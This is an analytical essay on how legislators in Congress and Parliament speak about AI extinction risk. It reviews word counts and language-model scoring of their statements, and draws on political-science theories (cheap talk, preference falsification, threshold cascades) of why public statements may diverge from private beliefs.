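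It gives little indication of the policies they want. Casar and Ansari joined, although Whitesides rejected the idea that Congress must choose between doing nothing and "banning AI altogether". Ritchie Torres, who had predicted in 2025 that the first country to build superintelligence would be the superpower of the century, also joined. Jill Tokuda, who had gone furthest in accepting Beall's warning at that hearing, was not among the founders.

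On the same day, Trahan published an outline of a stronger FRONTIER Act. The version she and Obernolte introduced in July would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Under the outline, federal law would override only weaker state laws, so California or New York could demand more than Congress did. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build better AI with little human involvement.

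Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November. Accepting them would mean giving up a single national standard, which is much of the reason companies want a federal law. Trahan may go ahead without him, but she would lose a Republican sponsor just when she needed Republican votes in the Senate. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, was drafting his own testing and auditing bill. He still hoped to pass the kill switch before the old Congress ended.

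The old Congress was busier with other parts of AI policy. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, after a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's links with China. Both parties recognised electricity costs and chip exports as problems, and Congress already had the tools to address them.

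Sanders spoke of extinction again in his Senate speech of 2 December and called AI a national emergency. The speech was part of a sustained effort: he had held his panel in April, arranged the September briefing and introduced his bill when he said he would. His bill and the others will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

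## What counts of legislators' speech show

Quotations from the members of Congress who made the strongest statements in September 2026 don't show how typical those members were, because several hundred others said little that reached a national audience. Some researchers have therefore counted words in official records or sorted transcript passages into themes. Others have used language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to score what politicians say. Most of this work deals with AI in general or with jobs. There seems to be no published count of how often members say "superintelligence" in Hansard or in the Congressional Record, the official report of proceedings in Congress.

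### Counting words

The number of mentions depends heavily on what researchers count as one. For the AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, the McKinsey Global Institute searched the debates of the Canadian House of Commons for the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". A remark counted once, however often the member repeated the phrase, but if the member used it again after somebody else had spoken, that counted separately. A short argument between two members could therefore add more mentions than a long speech about AI. The institute left out abbreviations, so remarks that used only "AI" did not count.

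According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025*, mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose by 21.3 per cent in 2024. This kind of total gives equal weight to a speech about AI in dairy farming and one about extinction.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts laws, regulations and witnesses at hearings. The number of witnesses at AI-related hearings in Congress rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, and was 102 in 2025. By that measure, Congress was less interested in AI in 2025 than in 2023. Yet more members raised loss of control at the China committee's hearing in June 2025 than at the Senate hearing of July 2023. The report also sorts the witnesses into 12 subjects, from energy to national security, none of which is loss of control or extinction.

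A search for more specific words would miss many relevant remarks. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Hunt's question in January 2026 was about "superintelligent AI", so a search for "superintelligence" would miss it. Three weeks earlier, Lord Fairfax's formal question quoted the head of MI5 on AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". It contained none of the usual terms, although Fairfax said "superintelligence" in the first sentence of his speech, according to Parallel Parliament. A search for "superintelligence", "extinction" or "existential" would also miss Raja Krishnamoorthi's warning to the China committee, which thezvi reproduced, of an AI army "that has broken loose from human control".

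A count of contributions to debates with "superintelligent" in the title would also include remarks about other things, such as Baroness Lloyd's answer in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones asks how ministers can claim to take superintelligence seriously when they have not even published a consultation. She replies that existing regulators already cover most AI, and mentions official guidance on data protection.

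In his written statement to the China committee, Beall (2025) was grateful that headlines about the AI race with China had partly woken Americans to "the existential challenge in front of us". He distinguished that race from the race towards superintelligence only afterwards. A researcher counting uses of the word "existential" would record his remark about the headlines as a warning about humanity's survival.

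Some tallies follow no counting rules. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi complained of "almost zero mentions" of catastrophic risk when Sam Altman and other executives appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025. The complaint fits the executives' hands-off message, but it is the impression of a writer who wanted to hear more about the subject.

### Scoring every member of Congress

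Language models can classify remarks by meaning, which avoids some of the problems of a keyword search. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for statements about AI by every current member of Congress. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how far competition with China drove their views. The post compared these scores with ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress. The work cost about $300.

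Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the writer left them out of the comparison. About 20 members took AGI seriously, with no obvious split between the parties. The writer thought the scores for existential risk looked "mostly like noise", except that Democrats had most of the highest ones. Members of both parties often mentioned China, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to make it their only concern.

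The post names 21 members who take AGI seriously: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders. The writer says seven of them are only or mostly concerned with the race against China. Six of the seven are Republicans, including Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who said that if America fell behind China in AI, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Some people would call the national disaster she warned of existential, but the writer classed her as unconcerned about safety, having told GPT-4o to look for members who saw a risk to humanity, "not just the US".

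The table applies three definitions of worry to the same 21 people, using the writer's own descriptions of them.

| Which members count as worried | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All who take AGI seriously, including those who fear losing to China | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Those with at least some concern about safety | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| The same, without those described as "somewhat" or "maybe" concerned | 2 | 8 | 1 |

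How the parties compare depends on what counts as existential risk. They are level if fear of losing to China is included, but Democrats outnumber Republicans by at least two to one if it is not. Concern about safety is also a loose category. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, talks about technology with both civilian and military uses, while Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, talks about jobs and AI's spiritual effects. Neither is obviously worried about losing control of AI.

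With so few people, reclassifying a couple of them can change the result. The writer also noticed that moderates might be less worried than members at either extreme, but admitted that the pattern was hard to see in the graph. A reader suggested that it might be an illusion. Most members are neither moderate nor worried, so the dots for unworried members are packed too densely to show the gap in the middle, while the same gap is easy to see among the few worried members.

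Another heading in the post is "Those who know the technology fear it." The evidence is that three of the members most concerned about safety have technical training. Bill Foster programmed neural networks at a physics laboratory in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's in machine learning. To support the heading, the writer would also need to show how many members with similar training are unworried.

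#### Errors in the search and the scores

The writer compared many of Claude's quotations with their sources and found that Claude had invented very few of them, though it made a minor mistake in at least one case. Missing statements are harder to detect. The 151 members may have said nothing about AI, or spoken about it only at town halls or on local radio, which a web search could easily miss. The models have more material on members who publish a lot. Jill Tokuda, for example, is listed as concerned about safety, but the writer warns that this is based on very few statements.

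GPT-4o's scoring adds noise. The writer averaged the numbers the model might have given, weighted by their probabilities, rather than using the single number it gave. If 90 and 30 were equally likely, the member received 60. A score of 60 can therefore mean that the model rated a member as moderately worried, or that its ratings were split between very worried and hardly worried. The averaging makes scores more stable but hides this difference. The writer checked a sample of the scores and found them reasonable, but did not report how often they matched a human's.

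The post was online by April 2026, at least four months before Jacob Coxon's resignation. The list does not include Eli Crane, or Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari, who sponsored the superintelligence ban that September. An article on Representative Dave Min's website reported his question about human destruction, but he asked it at an informal roundtable, which a search of hearing transcripts might not cover. The scores also date from before President Trump called the threat a hoax, so they cannot show whether Republicans became more cautious afterward.

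### Themes in six Senate hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) read a much smaller body of speech more closely. She studied the six hearings on AI oversight that Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 witnesses testified over 15 hours. The series began with the hearings of May and July 2023 and later covered subjects such as journalism and election deepfakes. Leach marked passages of about three lines, grouped them into themes and wrote notes on the assumptions participants shared.

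She found that senators took up three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were advancing the country's values by building it. In her view, these ideas made light regulation seem natural and drew attention away from existing harms such as discrimination and environmental damage.

Danger is not among Leach's three themes, although Blumenthal and several witnesses discussed human extinction. Leach quotes Stuart Russell's estimate that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, but not his question about how humans can keep power over machines more powerful than they are. She was looking for assumptions that most participants shared, and few senators shared Russell's fear, so a topic missing from her list is not evidence that nobody discussed it.

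Unlike a word count, her method can show how a claim changes as people repeat it. Altman told the senators that AI might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems "aren't yet capable" of it. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed cancer and climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat.

Leach is less convincing about where senators got their ideas. She quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker could not have picked it up from Dally's testimony. She also takes Blumenthal's prediction that a pause was not "going to happen" as unwillingness to consider slowing AI down. But he could have wanted a pause without expecting one, and his later licensing proposal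 could have slowed some companies considerably.

Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her own list of 21 witnesses puts the number between eight and 13, depending on who is counted. She assigns eight to the industry alone. Another three, including Yoshua Bengio, combine it with academia or research, and two more used to work in it. The total includes people who came to warn about the technology. In one passage she counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants, which doesn't match the list of 21. Stanford HAI put the industry's share of witnesses at all AI-related hearings in the same Congress at 27 per cent, compared with at least 38 per cent on Leach's list.

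Leach, the paper's only author, gives no measure of how far a second reader would have agreed with her choices and does not say how often each theme occurs. Her examples show that some senators talked this way, but not how many.

### Jobs in 33 parliaments

The largest study, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), is about AI and work. It does not measure how many legislators fear extinction, but it shows what researchers can do with a large collection of speeches. It is also the best available evidence on how legislators outside Britain, Canada and the United States talk about AI.

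Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the German Bundestag and the Australian House of Representatives, from January 2023 to April 2026. They searched the speeches in many languages for terms connected with AI and automation, keeping the search broad to avoid missing relevant speeches. This left 19,411 speeches. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to check each one in its original language, without giving it the speaker's party, and identified 5,317 that connected AI with work.

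Gemini also recorded whether each of these speeches presented AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done. To compare parties, Chueri and Törnberg used a statistical model that allows for differences between countries, parties and years, so that one parliament with many speeches would not decide the result.

The initial search picked up 1.06 per cent of speeches in 2023 and 1.70 per cent in early 2026. The share of these about work rose from 18 to 33.8 per cent. Speeches about both AI and work still made up well under 1 per cent of parliamentary speech.

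Most of the responses that speakers proposed would promote AI. Investment and help with adoption made up 55.2 per cent of them, regulation or restriction 21.8 per cent, training 20.6 per cent and compensation for people who lose out 2.3 per cent. Even speeches about regulation dealt more often with copyright and the creative industries than with employers' use of algorithms to manage staff.

The parties disagreed mainly about whether AI was a threat. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described a threat to workers, while 80 to 86 per cent of those from conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats and the radical right described an opportunity. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally. The radical right's optimism is surprising, because other researchers have found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote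 for such parties.

Speeches in Germany, Canada, Taiwan and the United States emphasized AI's opportunities much more than its risks, while those in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were among the most worried. Chueri and Törnberg advise caution about national rankings because parliaments keep records differently. They cite a speech from the German party Die Linke calling for public rules to protect workers, and one from the Australian Labor Party calling for tighter limits because of risks to employment or creative work.

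The parties don't necessarily line up in the same way on extinction. Fairfax is a Conservative and Josh Hawley is a Republican, and both have gone further on loss of control than most politicians to their left. A social democrat can worry a great deal about call-centre jobs but still think superintelligence is science fiction.

The collection is also not ideal for studying talk of extinction, because it covers only full sittings of lower houses or single-chamber parliaments. It leaves out the Lords debates of January 2026, the Senate hearings of 2023 and the China committee's hearing in 2025, which included much of the most serious discussion of loss of control. The European Parliament is missing too, because the study covers only national parliaments. Neither Chueri and Törnberg nor the AI Index reports give a count of "extinction" or "existential risk" for the Bundestag, the Australian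 parliament or the European Parliament.

Part of this gap would be fairly easy to fill. Gemini excluded 14,094 speeches because they were irrelevant or had too little to do with work, and these probably include any in which a member warned about losing control of AI. Chueri and Törnberg plan to release their data and code, so another team could use a model to search those speeches for such warnings.

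### Checking the scores

Chueri and Törnberg tested Gemini much more thoroughly than the LessWrong writer tested GPT-4o. On 538 speeches, Gemini and the lead human coder agreed 97.8 per cent of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. A second person read 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and agreement fell to 85.8 per cent. Corrected for chance agreement, the figures were 0.947 and 0.679, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model that does well on ordinary speeches can therefore be less reliable on borderline ones, and remarks about existential risk, such as Mace's comment about China, are often borderline.

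These tests compare one reader's interpretation of a speech with another's. If both agree that a senator called AI a threat to humanity, the senator very probably did. But their agreement cannot show that the senator meant it, because both are judging only the speech.

Legislators' votes are an unreliable guide even to what they say, though some researchers have used them as an outside check. Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Sentiment and position-taking analysis of parliamentary debates*, reviewed 61 computer-assisted studies of legislators' speech and found that 21 used votes as the correct answer when training or testing their methods. A speech by someone who voted for a bill counted as support for it. One team placed Swiss politicians on a scale by their speeches and then by their votes, and got quite different results. In earlier work on the British Parliament, Abercrombie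 and Batista-Navarro found that human readers' labels reflected the opinions in a speech better than the speaker's vote did.

Computer scientists who study such texts call opinions and emotions "private states" because other people cannot observe them directly. The methods described here measure only what legislators express. Researchers can make these methods more accurate by searching more widely, defining their terms more carefully and having people check the results. But even a perfectly accurate method would give the same score to two senators who made the same speech, one out of fear and the other out of calculation.

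## Why public statements can differ from private beliefs

Legislators gain or lose support by what they say, whether or not they believe it. A representative in 2022 might have read about AI and thought it could kill everyone, but expected her colleagues and the local paper to laugh if she said so. A senator in September 2026 might think the idea is science fiction, but fear looking complacent when reporters are asking every member about it. Both have a reason to hide what they think, and the theories that explain their behaviour are decades older than the debate about AI.

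### Position-taking

In *Congress*, first published in 1974, Mayhew (2004) argues that members of Congress want re-election above all and that this shapes both their behaviour and the policy they make. They advertise, making their names familiar while saying little about issues. They claim credit for benefits such as a dam or a post office, and they take positions on subjects their audience cares about. A claim of credit has to be believable because voters can check whether the post office exists, whereas a member can take a position just by speaking.

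According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, one member can do little about the performance of Congress as a whole, so a rational member concentrates on his or her own reputation. The positions members take as a result are usually popular and often vague.

Extinction risk lends itself to position-taking because politicians can't easily claim credit for a catastrophe that didn't happen, so almost all the electoral reward for raising the subject has to come from talking about it. In 2022 there was hardly any reward, so a representative who was worried about extinction would talk about something else, such as roads. In September 2026, a senator who isn't worried can say that AI must never threaten humanity, which almost nobody disputes, without having to say anything more.

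Political scientists have mostly studied position-taking through recorded votes, as Highton and Rocca point out in *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*. Members regularly take positions by voting, but in speeches they can avoid a subject entirely. Congress has hardly voted on loss of control over AI, so this research is of limited help here.

### Cheap talk

Voters may learn something from what politicians say, even knowing that politicians say popular things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a listener can learn from someone with an interest in misleading them. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. The message is free, the receiver can't check it, and the two want somewhat different actions. The paper shows that in equilibrium, when neither can do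 better by behaving differently, the sender reveals only a range within which the truth lies.

An example with invented numbers shows why a politician might misstate her beliefs. Suppose a senator knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 100, while voters consider every level equally likely. Voters want regulation to match the danger, but she always wants 10 points more. If voters believed the figure she gave, she would overstate the danger by 10 points. Once they learned to subtract 10, she would overstate it by 20.

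The politician can credibly tell voters only whether the danger is above or below 30. If she says "low", they choose a response of 15, the middle of the lower range, and if she says "high", they choose 65, the middle of the upper range. When the danger is exactly 30, she wants a response of 40, 10 points more than the voters would want, and 40 is equally far from 15 and 65. Below 30 she prefers the voters' response to "low", and above 30 their response to "high", so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted only 1 point more than the voters, she could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges. If she wanted 25 points more, they could learn nothing from her. This fits Crawford and Sobel's more general finding that, under certain assumptions, messages are more informative when the two sides want similar things.

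The theory helps explain why "AI is a serious risk" can cover such a wide range of estimates. It also suggests that listeners should consider what else a speaker wants. A member who has fought technology companies for years would probably call for AI regulation even if the danger were small, so the same speech is more informative from someone who usually opposes regulation. The theory fits less well in one respect, because few legislators know more about AI than the experts their voters can read, although they do know their own opinions better than anyone else does.

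Lying usually carries some penalty for a politician. Some economists have studied messages that the receiver can verify, so the sender can withhold information but can't lie. Others have studied "cheap talk", in which the sender can lie without any direct penalty. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines the case in between, where the sender can lie but is penalized for it. Legislators are in roughly that position, because nobody can verify their beliefs but anyone can look up what they said before. A senator who called extinction a fantasy in 2023 would find it harder to sound alarmed in 2026 than one who had never mentioned it.

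### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran developed a theory of preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his later book, which defines a private preference as what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures". A public preference is what the person actually conveys.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, wrote the choice as a sum:

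V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here x is the private preference and y is the public one. R is the value of the reputation that comes with expressing y. N is the value of integrity, which is greatest when y equals x and falls as y moves away from x. People choose the y that gives the largest total. Kuran was writing about support for governments, but the same reasoning applies to beliefs about danger if people are judged by them.

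Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a member who raises extinction in 2022 loses 5 points of reputation. The worried representative will keep quiet if she would lose only 3 points of integrity by hiding her opinion, and speak if she would lose 8. Now suppose that by September 2026 a member loses 5 points of reputation for dismissing the danger. The unworried senator will feign alarm if pretending would lose him 3 points of integrity, and refuse if it would lose him 8. Social pressure can therefore lead politicians to hide alarm in one year and feign it in another, even if nobody's opinion has changed.

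*Chameleon voters and public choice* (Kuran, 1987) showed that a policy few people favour in private can win strong public support. Secret voting would prevent this. The New Republic's *Private Truths, Public Lies*, a review of Kuran's later book, calls secret ballots a mixed blessing because exposing judgments to public scrutiny is sometimes useful. A secret vote on banning superintelligence would reveal more about what legislators think, but constituents couldn't hold anyone responsible for the result.

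Integrity also affects who changes sides and when. As the Shah of Iran's hold on power weakened in 1978, many of his supporters joined the opposition, but at different times. In Kuran's account, those who privately preferred the Shah most stayed with him longest, because pretending to oppose him would have been hardest for them. By the same logic, members who warn of extinction while people still laugh at the idea, or who dismiss it when alarm is popular, are likely to be among the most convinced of their view.

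Golman, in *Acceptable Discourse*, proposes that people feel pressure to express popular opinions because others treat opinions as evidence of values. What legislators say about AI can therefore affect their reputations. In 2022, colleagues might have thought a legislator who warned about extinction was gullible. By 2026, if a senator seemed unconcerned about the risk, voters might conclude that the senator was too close to AI companies or didn't care whether they lived.

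#### Members who can affect the outcome

Kuran's 1989 formula leaves out how much people care about the outcome, because he assumed that ordinary citizens, who have almost no influence on whether a government falls, ignore it. A legislator has more influence, and a committee chair can have a great deal. The New Republic describes a fuller version from Kuran's book, in which people weigh how much they want the outcome, how a statement affects their reputation, and the satisfaction of expressing what they think.

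A legislator who fears that AI could cause human extinction may hide that fear because she wants to reduce the risk. Suppose she chairs a committee and has a bill on testing AI systems. She thinks the word "extinction" would lose her three votes, so she talks about hackers instead. Someone who judged her beliefs by her speeches would list her as unconcerned about extinction.

Legislators can also stay silent, an option Kuran left out to keep his model simple. In the model everyone ends up supporting one side or the other, but a member of Congress can usually avoid talking about superintelligence. Silence is easier on the conscience than lying, so members who hide their alarm probably do so much more often by staying silent than by denying it. Kuran's definition covers silence only if listeners take it to mean that the member isn't worried.

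### What a statement reveals

Bayes' rule shows how much a listener should change their estimate of what a member believes after hearing the member speak. The change depends on how common the belief is and how often people who hold it and people who don't would say the same thing.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 30 per cent of members believe the risk of extinction is serious, and that 60 per cent of those believers say so in public. Of the other members, 20 per cent say so too, for any of the reasons above. The probability that a member who speaks is a believer is then

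(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%

If 300 members of a 1,000-member legislature believe that AI poses an existential risk, and 180 of them and 140 other members say so publicly, then a public statement raises the probability that a member believes it from 30 to 56 per cent. That is useful evidence of sincerity but far from proof. Of the 680 members who stay silent, 120 are believers, or about 18 per cent.

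Actions that could harm a politician's interests are stronger evidence of belief, because people who don't hold the belief are less willing to take them. A senator who contradicts a president from his own party might hurt his chance of renomination, and other actions might lose a politician votes or money. Suppose 300 of 1,000 members are believers, and 30 per cent of believers take such a step but only 3 per cent of other members do. Then 90 believers and 21 non-believers act, so the probability that a member who acts is a believer is about 81 per cent.

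The act is better evidence of belief because believers are ten times as likely as others to do it, but only three times as likely to make the statement. A sacrifice that deters both groups equally would not be evidence of belief, however painful it was. Not acting is only weak evidence of disbelief, because 70 per cent of believers don't act. It lowers the probability that a member is a believer from 30 to about 24 per cent.

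The table adds two more invented cases, in which 30 per cent of members are still believers and only the pressure on them differs.

| | Believers who do it | Others who do it | Total out of 1,000 | Chance that someone who does it is a believer | Chance that someone who doesn't is a believer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, moderate pressure | 60% | 20% | 320 | 56% | 18% |
| Costly act | 30% | 3% | 111 | 81% | 24% |
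| Statement when people ridicule the idea | 10% | 2% | 44 | 68% | 28% |
| Statement when alarm is popular | 90% | 70% | 760 | 36% | 13% |

The number of members warning about extinction rises from 44 to 760 between the last two cases, though there are still only 300 believers. A reporter who saw only the speeches would probably write that the legislature had changed its mind. A warning is fairly strong evidence of belief when people ridicule the idea, but adds little evidence when alarm is popular. Silence is almost no evidence about belief under ridicule. It becomes more informative when alarm is popular, because nine out of ten believers are then speaking.

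Two observers can hear the same statement and reasonably disagree about whether the speaker believes it. A cynic might start by assuming that only 5 per cent of members are believers. With the first set of numbers, hearing the statement would raise the cynic's estimate of the chance that the speaker is a believer to about 14 per cent, so the cynic would still think the speaker was probably pretending.

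When a legislator repeats a speech about AI risk, the repetition is further evidence of sincerity only if a believer was more likely than a pretender to give the speech again, perhaps because the subject had gone out of fashion in between. Otherwise, it should not count as new evidence, because a senator who feigned alarm the first time has the same reasons to feign it again.

### Common knowledge

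The pressure on a legislator depends partly on what other legislators say. One who worries about AI risk may keep quiet because she thinks she is alone, and her silence helps convince other worried legislators that they are alone too.

Suppose two senators who are worried about AI each attend a private briefing on its dangers, and neither knows that the other is worried. If a campaigner tells the first senator about the second, she learns that he shares her concern, but he still doesn't know that she would support him. He may therefore say nothing, and she can predict that. If each signs a list knowing that the other will read it, their positions become common knowledge, which people often need before they will take a risk together.

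A published list of supporters is designed to produce common knowledge. García Martínez describes a public stance as a verifiable signal that lawmakers understand the problem, care about it "and want others to know". A list can make it common knowledge that they signed, but not that they understand the problem or care about it, since each reader still has to guess why others signed.

In *Now out of Never*, Kuran describes how East Europeans hid their dislike of communist governments before the revolutions of 1989, and so misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. The governments seemed invincible, but public opposition could grow very quickly once enough people lost their fear.

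Evidence that many others are hiding the same opinion can start this process. Kuran adds in his 1989 paper that such evidence works only if enough people are already close to changing sides. Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which made a claim about what AI researchers privately believed, might have had this effect on members of Congress who were already worried. It would have had much less effect on those who had never thought about the subject.

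### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave a simple account of how such a process can spread or fail. Using a riot as his main example, he defined a person's threshold as the share of the group that must join before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them. The same definition works for signing a pledge about AI.

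Suppose 100 members each have a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must sign before they will. The member with a threshold of 0 signs first, which is enough for the member with a threshold of 1. Those two signatures are enough for the member with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

If the member with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first member would still sign, but nobody would be willing to sign second, and the cascade would stop. Journalists would describe the original legislature as united in alarm and the changed one as sensibly ignoring an eccentric member, though 99 of the 100 members have the same thresholds in both. Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals are like from what a group does.

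He also gave the rule in a general form. If r(t) is the share of members who have signed by round t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Signing stops when a round adds nobody new. Small differences in the thresholds can greatly change the final number of signers, even when the thresholds follow a bell curve. Granovetter found that in a group of 100 with an average threshold of 25, about six people would join if the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, was just below 12.2, and nearly everyone would join if it was just above.

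Real cascades may be less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that, in Granovetter's model, a little randomness in people's behaviour can make the result more predictable. For example, a member who meant to wait for two signatures might sign after one because an aide put the form in front of her. That would close the gap in the second group and let the cascade continue.

Friendships also affect whether people join. Granovetter describes a person with a threshold of 50 per cent in a crowd where 48 out of 100 people have joined. He has 20 friends there, 15 of whom have joined, and they influence him twice as much as strangers do. Counting each friend twice, he sees 63 participants out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins. Similarly, a campaign could win over a member whose closest colleagues had signed, even if most of the legislature had not.

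In Granovetter's model, a person's threshold is how many others must act before that person joins in, and people can join in despite privately disagreeing. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think stealing was right or particularly want to do it. None could admit this without losing status, so they went along with one another. Members of a party could likewise all warn of extinction from AI while most of them privately thought the danger was exaggerated.

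The basic model also assumes that people who join don't regret it as more people follow. Granovetter notes that a cautious person might join a riot when half the crowd has and leave when it grows large enough to bring in the authorities. Similarly, a Republican might welcome 20 Democratic co-signatories to a pledge as evidence of broad support but want to withdraw when there are 200, because the pledge now looks like a Democratic cause.

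### Did British support spread this way?

García Martínez's account of ControlAI's campaign sounds much like a threshold model. The first signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters thought signing was riskier and had no colleagues to point to. Support then grew steadily until 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed, after which each new signature took less effort.

Granovetter's simplest example doesn't predict faster growth after 40 or 50 signatures. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before they do. With thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99, exactly one person joins in each round, so growth never speeds up. To explain the faster growth, many parliamentarians would need thresholds near 40 or 50, and there is no independent evidence that they had them. Granovetter called it tautological to infer people's thresholds from the order in which they joined,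 since some set of thresholds will fit almost any sequence.

Granovetter suggested using people's characteristics to predict their thresholds, then testing the predictions on a different group. David Dozier had tried this with data on family planning in 23 Korean villages. He estimated what influenced women's thresholds in 18 villages and used the results to predict how many women in the other five would adopt family planning. The method did much better than ordinary statistical methods, but only when the characteristics explained more than about half the variation in thresholds. Granovetter also warned that some of the characteristics were not truly independent of adoption. Nobody seems to have done anything similar with ControlAI's signatories.

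Without such a test, several other explanations are possible, including an outside event that affected many people at once. Granovetter borrows the sociologist Max Weber's example of people on a street who open their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain. García Martínez mentions two possible causes of this kind: the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which led some parliamentarians to doubt existing law, and the visible pace of AI development. In America, Josh Hawley sent OpenAI a letter in September 2026 about the company's own security incident. The letter contained 16 questions, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. He might well have sent it even if no colleague had mentioned extinction.

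Constituents' emails may also explain some of the signatures. They apparently led directly to few, but they may have helped indirectly by making MPs more willing to take a meeting. Introductions by existing supporters probably did more, but they don't necessarily fit the threshold model either. A colleague's introduction may only get the campaigner a meeting, after which the politician decides on the merits, regardless of how many others have signed.

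ControlAI's staff may also have become more persuasive. García Martínez writes that they had to refine their explanation repeatedly and that briefing lawmakers, like playing tennis, takes practice. Better persuasion alone could have raised the share of politicians who signed after a meeting.

Researchers could tell some of these explanations apart if they had the date of every meeting and signature. If colleagues' support mattered, members should have been more likely to sign soon after their political friends did, even in months with little AI news. If outside events mattered more, politicians whom ControlAI had never contacted should have become more vocal at about the same time. García Martínez reports that people outside the campaign became involved, but she attributes this to supporters' public statements, so their involvement doesn't settle the question. Most likely several causes worked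 together, and the faster growth is only weak evidence of a cascade.

Even in a genuine cascade, someone who waits for 45 colleagues may have been worried from the start and wanted company.

### Convenient and partial beliefs

These theories assume that a person already has a belief and decides whether to reveal it, but incentives sometimes affect the belief itself. A motivated belief is one that someone holds partly because it is useful or comfortable. A representative whose district depends on building data centres has good reason to hope that warnings about AI are wrong. He may read the sceptics more carefully than the alarmists, remember the predictions that failed, and so be sincere when he says that the danger is exaggerated.

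The same can happen to someone who has spent a year promoting a ban. Her standing depends on the danger being real, so she may be too quick to accept new evidence for it. Both people's statements would reliably show what they believe but would be poor evidence of how dangerous AI is.

Feigned alarm may also become real. To answer questions after his speech, the unworried senator has to read about the experiments and talk to researchers, and some of what he learns may persuade him. Because his public words stay the same, he may not notice the change, and he may later think he was worried all along. According to *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car*, a blog post summarising Kuran's work on 1989, people who join a growing movement late portray themselves as long-time members. A legislator's account of when he became concerned is therefore weaker evidence than what he said at the time.

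The calculations with Bayes' rule divide members into believers and others, but belief comes in degrees, so someone has to choose a cutoff. If a believer is anyone who puts the chance of extinction above 10 per cent, two members at 9 and 11 per cent fall into different groups, though they hardly disagree. A member's estimate also doesn't determine how they will act. One who puts the chance at 2 per cent may find that intolerable and campaign for years, while one who puts it at 20 per cent may decide that nothing can be done and work on other issues.

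Many people's estimates of AI risk change too often for a sharp line between public statements and private beliefs to mean much. A legislator might leave a briefing frightened, then spend three days on the budget and hardly think about AI. She could say on Tuesday that the possibility of AI ending humanity terrifies her, say on Friday that people are getting carried away, and be honest both times.

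## What is known about legislators' private views

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks members of Congress, MPs, state legislators or senior legislative staff, in confidence, how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Such answers could be compared with legislators' speeches. The available evidence comes from surveys on related questions rather than extinction itself, anonymous remarks to reporters, accounts by people who brief politicians, and politicians' own recollections. The surveys are the most systematic of these sources. The people who brief politicians discuss extinction with them directly, but are also campaigning on the subject.

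### Surveys on related questions

Researchers have surveyed groups other than legislators about AI's worst possible outcomes. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, cites polls in which members of the public expressed concern about existential threats, and a large survey in which AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes "non-negligible probabilities". It reports only one known earlier study of American policymakers' views on AI, in which Horowitz and Khan asked 690 local officials about adopting technologies such as autonomous vehicles and autonomous surgery.

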